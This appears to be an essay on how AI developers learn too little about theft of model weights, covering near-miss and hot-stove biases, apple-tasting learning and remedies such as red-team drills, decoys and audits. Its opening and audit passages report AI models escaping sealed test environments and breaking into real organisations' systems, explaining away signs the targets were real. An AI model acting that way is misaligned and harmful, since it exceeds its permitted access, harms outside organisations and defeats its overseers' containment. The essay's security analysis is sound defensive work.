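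A company may also discover a break-in and tell nobody outside. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI. The public learned of the break-in from the *New York Times* in July 2024, so for over a year after OpenAI found it, other developers did not know to look for something similar.

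Anthropic learned of three security incidents involving its models only by searching old records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to check 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, then gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

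The intruders in these three incidents were AI models, and nobody stole weights. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, but the company found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

### How missing feedback misleads

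Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on one, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the corresponding human bias the hot stove effect. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so they find out if good luck made an option look better than it is, but not if bad luck made one look worse. This biases them against new and risky options.

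Suppose a security procedure slows research by 10%, but in its first month the slowdown appears to be either 0% or 20%, with equal probability. Companies that see a 20% slowdown abandon the procedure and go on believing that figure. The others keep the procedure and learn that the slowdown is 10%. The companies' average estimate is then 15%, and none of them estimates less than 10%.

This bias usually leads a developer towards too little security, because strong security is the unfamiliar option and its drawbacks appear at once. Weak security seldom causes visible harm, since the developer may not notice a theft. But a developer that has suffered a public theft may avoid weaker security for years, even for harmless models, and never learn that it would have been enough. Similarly, *Hot Stove Effect* cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that managers who had worked at firms that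 went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less.

Careful reasoning does not remove the bias. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people merely choose a disappointing option less often, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule also underestimate an option's value. Reacting more slowly to bad results reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes people stick with options that really are poor. A developer could give each new procedure a fixed trial of, say, six months, and accept that some bad procedures will last longer than they should.

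Lucky escapes can mislead a developer in another way. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss, where only chance had prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

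If a routine restart disconnects an intruder who has copied 90% of a model's weights, the board hears that no model was lost and may conclude that its security works. If directors react as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did, they may approve weaker protection even though their official risk estimate hasn't changed.

A near miss can also make people more cautious. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as one that almost happened. In an experiment described in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, a near miss led people to choose safer responses when the researchers presented the outcomes as gains. A board frightened by a near miss might therefore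 demand far more protection than its models need.

People sometimes buy too much security even when nothing has frightened them into it. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* reports an experiment with 4,800 people in four countries, who often chose more insurance and protection than was economically optimal. But they were protecting themselves, whereas much of the harm from stolen weights falls on people outside the company.

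### The apple-tasting problem

Computer scientists have studied how to learn when only some mistakes are visible. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced the problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with a worker in a packaging plant who judges apples by their appearance. The worker finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, and learns nothing about the apples left untasted.

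If a security team investigates an alert, it finds out whether there was an intruder, but if it dismisses the alert, it may never know. The team sees all its wasted investigations but few of its missed intruders, so it learns from experience to investigate less. The bias reverses when the team decides who may have access to a model. If it refuses an outside researcher, it never learns whether the researcher would have done harm, while a harmful approval may become obvious, so it may refuse too often.

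The standard remedy is to taste a few apples at random that one would otherwise have rejected, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does when training an AI system. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the original guarantee for this approach:

Expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2 × √(T × M₋)

For a security team, T is the number of alerts. M₊ is the most investigations the team would waste, and M₋ the most intruders it would miss, if it always learned afterwards whether each alert was a real intrusion.

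Suppose there are 10,000 alerts, M₊ is 20 and M₋ is 4. With full feedback, the team makes at most 24 mistakes. Without it, the limit is 20 + 2 × √40,000 = 420. The extra mistakes come from checking 2% of dismissed alerts at random. These checks waste up to 200 investigations. It also takes 50 attempts, on average, before a random check catches a kind of intruder that the team had wrongly learned to ignore, so four such kinds add about 200 more mistakes.

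This is an excellent result for a spam filter. With a million alerts, the limit is 4,020 mistakes, or 0.4%. Raman and colleagues proved a similar result for cases where even the best rule is sometimes wrong. But for model weights, 50 attempts by the same kind of intruder are far too many if a single success is enough to take them. The formula counts a missed intruder and a wasted investigation as equal mistakes. If a missed intruder does at least 2,500 times as much harm as a wasted investigation, investigating every alert minimizes the total harm in this example.

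The apple taster also always learns whether the apple was good, while a developer that lowers its security for a year as an experiment may not find out whether anyone took the weights. An intruder who sets off no alert does not appear in the calculation either.

### Ways to get the missing feedback

A developer can create some of the missing feedback itself and get more from others.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
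|---|---|---|
| Simulated thefts | How often the team notices a known theft | Whether a real thief has succeeded |
| Decoy files | That somebody is looking where nobody should | A thief who knows where the real weights are |
| Outside audits | Missing controls and overlooked records | A theft that left no record |
| Incident sharing | Attacks at other companies that are worth looking for | Thefts that no company noticed |
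| Near-miss reports | Weaknesses that have not yet led to a loss | Near misses that nobody recognised |

A developer can simulate a theft by hiring a red team, specialists who imitate attackers, to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights. Because the developer knows exactly when the theft took place, it can measure what its security team noticed and how fast. Mandiant recommends running such tests regularly. If the team notices three thefts out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. The chance that a real theft happened in a year when the team noticed none would then be between 8% and 19%. If the team noticed 30 thefts in a hundred tests, that chance would narrow to between 13% and 16%.

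However, the measured detection rate applies only to attackers like the red team, who cannot threaten an employee's family or spend ten years placing an agent in the company. A security team that catches 90% of simulated thefts might catch very few by a leading state, so finding no thefts would be much weaker evidence that none occurred than the table suggests.

A decoy is a file that looks like model weights but has no legitimate use, so almost any attempt to copy it is suspicious. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an intruder who steals the weights also touches the decoy, and a 1% chance that somebody touches it by accident in a year without a theft. If the developer initially puts the chance of a theft that year at 20%, its estimate rises to 91% if somebody touches the decoy and falls only to 13% if nobody does. An engineer who works with the real weights every day would know which file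 to avoid, so decoys offer little protection against the insiders who can do the most harm.

Outside auditors can notice what a company's own staff no longer see. Even preparing for an outside review helped Anthropic, which found its fourth incident while gathering records for METR's evaluators. Outsiders can also challenge a company's account of its mistakes. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that their targets were real. It gave METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. But no auditor can certify that nobody has ever copied a file, especially if the intruder deleted the logs.

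Developers can learn from each other's security incidents if they share them. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published an embarrassing report, and the affected organisations then learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. Sharing would also speed up learning in the quiet-year example. Ten companies with similar security and similar attackers could collect 26 quiet company-years in under three years if they all reported honestly. But a company that reports a theft is embarrassed while its competitors get most of the benefit, so many may prefer to wait, as OpenAI did in 2023. A legal duty to report would help, but only with thefts that someone has noticed.

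Near misses are probably more common than thefts, so they give a developer more to learn from. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real) defines them as potentially successful attacks that a person or a system stops just in time, and sorts them partly by which of the two intervened. The difference matters because a system that blocks an attack will probably block the same attack again, but an employee who notices one may be absent the next time.

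Dillon and Tinsley think organisations miss a chance to learn when they do not hold managers accountable for near misses. But staff who expect punishment will report fewer of them. A developer can protect the person who reports one and still require the manager to fix the weakness. Each report should also estimate how likely the same attack would be to succeed on another day, so that the board does not mistake luck for good security.
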